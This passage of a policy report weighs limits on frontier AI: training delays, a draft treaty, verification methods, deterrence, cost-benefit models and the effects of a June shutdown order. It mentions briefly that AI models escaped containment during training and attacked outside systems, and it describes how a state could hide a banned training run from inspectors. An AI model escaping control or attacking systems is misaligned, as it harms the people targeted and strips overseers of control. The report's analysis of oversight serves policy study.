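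Anthropic's delay is longer, and no incident prompted it. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

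Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly short and compares the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

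Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days. The 14-day rule therefore mainly provides time to test each model before it helps build the next, though two weeks is little time for that.

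### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2025 its researchers drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, but would let people keep using existing models.

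The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and any later-stage training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers would have to declare runs above 10<sup>22</sup> and let inspectors monitor them. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 38 times as much compute as the ban would allow. The limits are far stricter than American or European law, which attaches duties to large runs but does not forbid them.

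The chip rules are equally strict. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would take about 18 days to reach the declaration threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold. An unregistered group could therefore do little on its own, but many universities and small companies would have to register.

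Better algorithms would allow the same compute to train more capable models each year, so the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This ban is the most intrusive part of the draft because it covers theoretical work and small experiments as well as large-scale computing. A government that accepted the security case for limiting large training runs might still reject the research ban to protect free inquiry. Without the ban, though, the training limits would have to be lowered repeatedly.

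MIRI's researchers concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. It could also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present race does. They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because racing is more dangerous. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe much lower than they do will probably think the drawbacks are too great.

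### What inspectors could see

A treaty of this kind would rely on several ways of checking at once.

| Method | Large training run | Small run | Algorithmic research | Existing models doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Shows who has the means | Misses it if a few chips disappear | Misses it | Misses it |
| Inspecting data centres | Detects it at declared sites | Detects it only at sites they visit | Finds traces in logs | Detects it if they can read the logs |
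| Reports from chips | Detect it on chips that report | Detect it on chips that report | Miss it | Show activity, seldom its purpose |
| Intelligence gathering | Likely to notice the building and power | Usually misses it | Finds it with luck | Usually misses it |
| Whistleblowers | Many people would know | A few people would know | Often the only source | Some people would know |

Chips are the easiest place to start, because a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the best ones. A register could record each new chip and follow it to its owner. Chips already sold are harder to track. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the speed used above, just 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>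 operations in 29 days. A register would become more reliable as the chips sold before it began wore out, unless a country built secret factories.

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal the largest data centres. One with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, but a secret cluster of 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts and could fit into an ordinary industrial building.

Inspectors admitted to a data centre can compare its records with what its machines are doing. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, secretly assigns 1,000 to a banned run and falsifies their logs. If inspectors choose chips at random and rerun some of the work logged for each, 300 checks give them a 95% chance of catching at least one false log (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). Hiding a small run inside a monitored site is therefore riskier than putting the same chips in an undeclared building.

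Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material and sites that governments declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared nuclear work. Governments later agreed on an additional protocol that gave the agency wider access in countries that accepted it. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors a similar right to visit suspicious buildings, including ones smaller than a uranium plant.

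A trusted server could also check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem further away, but not closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this type. Amodei supports an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on exported chips. These checks would help to detect smuggling, but they would not show what a chip is computing.

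*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes more ambitious methods. Chips could have built-in security features that record their work, or inspectors could attach separate devices that monitor the chips and the traffic between them. The devices would check the work on site and report to the other side only whether it followed the rules, so a country would not have to hand over its model weights. Including whistleblower schemes and other methods that rely on people, Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The paper also covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips.

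*Inference*, the use of a trained model, is hard to check even on monitored chips. Training used to be easier to recognize because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly. But in reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers, which looks much like serving customers and can be done at scattered sites. A country could also obey every training limit while running thousands of AI agents that search for better algorithms. To detect that, inspectors would need to examine records of what the agents were asked to do, which also contain companies' and citizens' secrets.

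Algorithmic research leaves the least evidence. A few scientists can test an idea on a small cluster without writing down the result. Intelligence agencies might intercept their messages, but whistleblowers are more likely to recognize what the work means. Whistleblowers already matter inside companies. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. A Chinese or American scientist who exposed a secret state programme would face far greater danger than a company whistleblower. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

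Even weak methods can deter cheating if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 12% chance of detecting a violation have about a 32% chance together (1 − 0.88<sup>3</sup>). That is just enough to deter cheating in the game where a cheater gains 3 and loses 10 if caught. But the methods are rarely independent. For example, a run on smuggled chips in an unmarked building escapes the register, the inspectors and the chips' own reports.

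The system could also wrongly accuse a compliant country. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years is about 40%. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about banned weapons that turned out not to exist. A treaty therefore needs a way to answer an accusation, such as a quick inspection, before anyone imposes a penalty.

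On present evidence, monitoring under a treaty could probably detect a large training run, especially one lasting months. A treaty could make small runs harder and riskier, but monitoring would not be certain to find them or research done by a few trusted people. This limitation matters more if small groups can reach dangerous capabilities without large computing clusters, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve.

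### Which governments might agree

China has to be part of any lasting agreement. Its leaders increasingly acknowledge the danger of losing control of AI, but they also suspect a slowdown is meant to keep China behind. Amodei welcomes American steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a sensible start because neither side has to reveal its models or give up any capability. It might also prevent one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

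A limit on training would require much more. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, but these aims conflict. A register of chips works only if China declares the ones it has, including those it got in violation of American controls. China is unlikely to do this while the United States uses that information to cut off its supply. An amnesty for existing chips, or access to more in exchange for monitoring, might persuade it, but either would weaken the controls that Amodei considers essential.

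The United States is an equally large obstacle. Trump rejects a slowdown, and Garekar judged in September that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called Anthropic's proposals an unprecedented regime of AI arms control that might be imperative but would be hard to achieve. The agreement on "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi reported in November has no published limits or inspections.

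Other governments have started with declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, since a safeguard that fails at one company may also fail at another.

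Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could reach more of the countries that matter. Prime Minister Burnham plans to seek it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its statements, so the United States or China could dilute the text or ignore it.

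The broadest proposal came from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who on 23 November called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A UN process would include countries that have no frontier developers but share the danger. A year is very short for negotiating a treaty with inspections, though it might be enough to agree on what counts as a serious incident and who must report it. The two countries with the most capable models could agree on verification first and let others join later.

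### Deterrence instead of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter any bid to dominate AI. They doubt that governments will wait for a treaty, and think rival states are already close to such a system of deterrence, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres far from cities.

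The main advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't require a treaty, and states already have some of the means to carry it out. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It slowed the programme but didn't end it. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in a 2015 deal, but the United States left the deal three years later and the dispute remained unresolved.

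Deterrence also requires much of the same information as a treaty. A state has to know that its rival is approaching a dangerous capability, and know it early enough to act. If the decisive advance is a new algorithm or a small training run, the state may find nothing to attack. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of the model's weights kept elsewhere. A threat to bomb a site in the United States or China is hard to believe, because both countries have nuclear weapons and might retaliate.

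Deterrence and agreement can support each other, since fear of sabotage could help deter states from violating a treaty. But a state that relies on sabotage alone has to decide whether to attack based on its own intelligence, whereas under a treaty it can ask for an inspection first.

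## Weighing the costs and deciding when to lift a restriction

A government that cannot get a treaty may still restrict the companies on its own territory. It then has to decide whether the restriction will do more good than harm, and when to lift it.

### The three questions courts ask

Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and the European Union review many government restrictions with a *proportionality test*, which grew out of German rulings on police powers. It usually asks:

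1. Does the restriction serve its aim?
2. Would a milder measure serve the aim about as well?
3. Is the gain worth the loss?

American courts do not use the test under that name, but in the most serious free speech cases they ask something close to the second question.

A security order can fail this test. In 2009 the British Treasury told the country's financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013 because the government had not justified singling out one bank when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. By that reasoning, a British court might have asked why the June order covered only Anthropic when, according to the company, rival models could find the same software flaws.

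The answers depend on the aim, so officials have to state it first.

| Question | Six-month freeze on frontier training | 30-day delay before release |
|---|---|---|
| Does it serve its aim? | Yes against escapes during training, at the companies it binds. No against misuse of models already on sale | Yes against misuse, if defenders have the model in the meantime. No against escapes during training |
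| Would a milder measure do? | Perhaps training without internet access, outside monitors, or a power to stop a single run | Perhaps filters on dangerous requests, if they hold |
| Is the gain worth the loss? | Only if the danger is large and rivals are well behind | Usually, because the loss is small |

The case for the six-month freeze is weakest against milder measures. After an escape in September, OpenAI halted its frontier training for 11 days and then cut it off from the live internet. Officials who want the freeze would have to explain why containment like this is not enough. They could reply that no outsider can yet check it. That is a good reason for a freeze that lasts until inspectors are in place, but not for deciding in advance that it should last six months.

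### The break-even sum

The third question is partly arithmetic. A restriction pays if:

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the restriction

Suppose a six-month freeze costs the economy $60 billion, and the harm it might prevent is a wave of cyberattacks costing $2 trillion. To break even, the freeze has to cut the probability of those attacks by three percentage points (60 ÷ 2,000). Suppose also that six months of protection would halve the probability, and that the protection ends when a rival releases an equally capable model. If the rival needs three months, the freeze reduces the probability by only a quarter. The table gives the net gain or loss in billions of dollars.

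| Probability without a freeze | Rival needs 1 month | Rival needs 3 months | Rival needs 6 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −57 | −50 | −40 |
| 10% | −43 | −10 | +40 |
| 20% | −27 | +40 | +140 |
| 40% | +7 | +140 | +340 |

The rival's delay is the easier of the two assumptions to check. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes better open weights, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January at four months.

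The gap also depends on the tests. An earlier study, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot train for. All these figures compare publicly available models. Leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so a freeze on training would start from a somewhat larger lead.

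With a three-month gap, the freeze in the example is worthwhile if the probability of the attacks is above 12%. The threshold falls to 9% with a four-month gap and 6% with a gap of six months or more, so disagreement over the gap changes it by a factor of two at most. Estimates of the probability differ far more, from well below 1% to above 20%, so in most disputes whether the freeze is worthwhile depends mainly on the probability. The exception is a model whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere. Withholding it gains almost nothing, however likely an attack is, because the model adds almost no risk.

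The size of the harm also matters. If the attacks would cost $100 billion, the freeze would have to cut their probability by 60 percentage points, more than it could in any row of the table.

A 30-day delay is much easier to justify. If it costs $1 billion and the attacks would cost $2 trillion, it has to reduce their probability by only 0.05 percentage points to break even. It is also shorter than any of the estimated gaps, so it would normally end before a rival caught up, whereas a six-month freeze is longer than several of them.

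When the risk is human extinction, almost no financial cost is a good argument against a freeze. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $60 billion freeze would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 57,000. The serious objections are that a freeze would not reduce the risk or that waiting would itself cause deaths.

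### Jones: growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Jones assumes that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% or 2% chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

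yearly risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) ≤ yearly growth

At a 1% risk, the left side is 6% and the society should go ahead. At 2% it is 12%, so the society should stop at once. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up.

If the society runs the AI, people get richer and value their lives more, so at some point it should stop. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists express with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. The society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction.

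A second version of the model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start and also allows AI to save lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
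| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it several times over. The gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life, so the ceiling on the value of wealth does not limit that gain. The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

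The main objection is that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would justify more caution. The second version counts future people, but as additions to a total. If the model gives more weight to the future and AI halves the death rate, a γ of 2 makes a 91% risk of extinction acceptable, because the survivors' descendants would be so numerous and live so long. Few people who worry about future generations would accept that gamble. The model also uses American incomes. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept higher risks, so the answer depends on which country's citizens choose.

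Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code for the results on pauses. With the new code, a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions. Spending money on safety is another alternative to stopping. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

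### Bostrom: when to launch

Bostrom starts with a simplified gamble on whether to launch superintelligence. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

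These cut-offs apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the best delay is then usually a few years at most. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. He therefore prefers a pause before full use to a freeze on training now. He also finds that people do better when the launch decision is based on test results than when the date is fixed in advance.

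The models probably overstate the harm of short pauses. They use an annual death rate of 2.5% before the launch. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are decades from death. At that rate, about 31 million people die in six months. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a six-month delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

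The main objection is that Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Häggström's calculation includes 10<sup>16</sup> future people, which would make the same delay worthwhile if it cut the risk by three in a billion. Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Average life expectancy can also make a terrible gamble look good. At a 96% risk, it rises, but only because of the one case in 25 in which anybody survives. Bostrom's later models account for people's dislike of such gambles, which makes the recommended delays longer.

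Both models are most useful for identifying what people disagree about. A legislator who has decided whether to count future generations, and how much to expect AI to improve medicine, can see which policy the models support. Neither model can provide the probability that a particular freeze would prevent a disaster.

### What the June shutdown cost

The June order offers a rare chance to measure the cost of a restriction. Three days after it, about 100 cybersecurity leaders published an open letter saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) lists Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security among the signatories. The signatories know the work well, but the loss they described was a prediction.

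The best measurement covers ordinary programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. Hua counted how many of the developers' proposed changes to public software projects became part of the project within a week.

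Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. The developers who lost the model kept up their pace, proposing 4.8 changes a day before its release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards. When Fable 5 came back, they used it for only about a quarter of their work.

These results do not show that shutdowns are harmless. More than 90% of the changes were accepted anyway, so a better model could not have raised the rate much. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the accepted changes had been accepted by their own author, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, too short for anyone to depend on it. Suddenly losing a model that companies had used for a year would probably do more damage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that customers'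 continuity plans had not covered a withdrawal that the law requires and the supplier cannot fix.

Evidence from an earlier case is also mixed. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. People still cite that figure, but a later version with more data, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced it. The later version found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done.

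None of these studies measured cyber defence, where the newest model may matter more. Some evidence suggests that defenders had substitutes for it. Axios reports that the security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one. The comparison covers only one batch of flaws in one program, and nobody has reported how much effort went into each search.

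Attackers also have substitutes for restricted models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Even a few weeks' wait for better tools could therefore hurt defenders.

### Lost customers and concentrated power

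Several writers argue that the June order drove customers towards Chinese AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, believes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open-weight models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects countries to turn to Chinese products. The argument makes sense, since a hospital in Lyon has good reason to keep a model that Washington can't switch off. But neither piece gives sales figures from before and after the order, and Chinese models were already attractive because they are cheap. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, though it can still regulate AI at home.

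The loss depends on the type of restriction. Customers can plan for a 30-day delay that applies to every new model. An order issued on a Friday evening that removes a product they already use gives them a reason to leave, even if it lasts only 18 days. A six-month freeze takes nothing away from customers, but it gives a rival that is three months behind time to overtake the restricted developer.

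Restrictions can also concentrate power. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use control over access as leverage against companies for political reasons. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a republished article from The Conversation, suggests that a pause could benefit the leading companies by delaying stricter laws and holding back smaller competitors. It would also let them earn money from existing models and give them a respectable explanation if progress was slowing anyway. These motives are not evidence of what has happened. To help show whether a restriction holds back smaller competitors, a regulator could publish how many newcomers apply for permission, how many get it and how long each waits.

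### Medicine, safety research and the jump after a freeze

A six-month freeze delays a new drug by six months only if researchers are waiting for a better model to find it. If hospitals and regulators already have more promising drugs than they can test, the freeze doesn't delay new drugs. Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to arrive slowly, because new treatments need long trials. A freeze on general frontier models can also exempt specialized medical tools. A freeze could still delay new drugs substantially if a much more capable model would also speed up the trials, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

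Restrictions harm safety research directly, because some dangers appear only in the most capable models. A freeze on training still leaves researchers the newest existing models, and it could free computing power for studying them. The loss is therefore small at first and grows as researchers run out of useful things to learn from those models. A ban on access is worse for safety research because it takes away the models researchers already have.

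A freeze can also end with a jump in capability. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during the freeze, developers will use all the improvements at once when it ends. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run after a one-year freeze would achieve as much as a run with six times the computing power before it. If the developer's supply of chips also doubled during that year, the multiple would be 12. With the same rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, a six-month freeze would give a multiple of about 3.5.

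Such a model would be no more capable than the one developers would have reached without a freeze, but reaching it in one step would be riskier because they would have no intermediate models on which to discover problems. The jump would be smaller than these figures suggest if the freeze also slowed research on algorithms, which relies on large experiments and increasingly on the newest models. No freeze on AI training has lasted long enough to test this.

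Officials can reduce the jump in AI capability when a freeze ends by lifting it in steps and testing after each one. After a year-long freeze, the new limit would have to start at about a sixth of the old one, measured in computing operations, to offset improvements in algorithms.

### Writing the end into the rule

An expiry date forces somebody to make the case for a restriction again, but only if the people who imposed it can't extend it alone. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A legislature can also renew powers out of habit. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven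 days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then issue new ones.

People who fear extinction may object that a fixed end date could lift a freeze while the danger remains, or encourage developers to wait. To address this, the rule can replace the freeze on that date with a milder restriction, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and let the legislature extend the freeze if it publishes its reasons.

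The reviewers need to see the secret evidence and be independent of the agency that issued the order. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, who sees classified material and publishes reports on how officials use their powers. A reviewer of AI restrictions would also need technical staff. The agency that Rasser proposes would publish its reasons for an emergency order, but it would still be the first to judge whether the order was justified.

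The hardest part of a restriction to draft is the test for lifting it. The June order did not include one, and laboratories could not meet the one in the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research, if it had one at all. A useful test is one the restricted company can pass through its own efforts.

| Part of the rule | Wording that lets a restriction drift | Wording that helps to end it |
|---|---|---|
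| Expiry | "Until further notice" | "For 90 days, unless the legislature votes to extend it" |
| Review | "The department will keep the order under review" | "A reviewer from outside the department reports publicly by day 60" |
| Test for lifting it | "When the risk has been addressed" | "When outside testers make 3,000 attempts and none gets past the safeguard" |
| Research | "Approved research may continue" | "Listed safety and defence work may continue; officials answer other requests within 10 days" |

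The table uses 3,000 attempts because a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many. Real attackers can invent methods that repeated tests don't cover, so the rule should also require testers to try new ones. The regulator should choose the testers and can keep the questions secret, as long as the company knows which ability the questions test and what score it needs.

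A rule should include research exemptions from the first day. In 2014 some biologists studying the MERS virus had to stop and wait for officials to exempt them. An AI rule could let safety researchers, vetted defenders and the developer's own security staff, including foreign employees, keep using existing models. New training runs are riskier to exempt, because a company could describe almost any experiment as safety research. Limiting the size of exempt runs and requiring companies to publish the results would discourage this.

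### Signs that a restriction is failing

If restricted work moves abroad, the country that imposed the restriction loses the work without reducing the danger much. Regulators can watch for researchers leaving, companies training models in foreign data centres, and users getting around a ban, which can happen within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for bypassing censorship after Italy banned ChatGPT.

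During a freeze, the gap between the leader and its rivals will shrink even if the freeze is working, because the leader has stopped. Whether the rivals keep advancing after they catch up is a better measure of success. If they pass the leader, the freeze is only changing who leads, but if they stall at the leader's level, they probably depended on copying it, and the freeze is holding back the whole field.

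Conditions that keep changing are another bad sign. Officials may have good reason to add a requirement when they discover a new danger, but they should be able to say what the danger is. If a company fixes the fault that prompted an order and then receives an unrelated demand, officials are probably using the order to bargain over something else. A public list of conditions, with the date and reason for each change, would make this easier to detect.

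The last sign is a lack of published evidence. While the June order was in force, Tech Policy Press noted that officials had not released the letter, so outsiders knew its scope and reasons mostly second-hand. One report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, while other accounts mentioned only the jailbreak as the cause. These explanations call for different remedies, and outsiders could not judge whether the order suited either. If an agency asks to extend a restriction and still cannot publish what danger it found, what has changed since and who has checked, the legislature should let the restriction expire.
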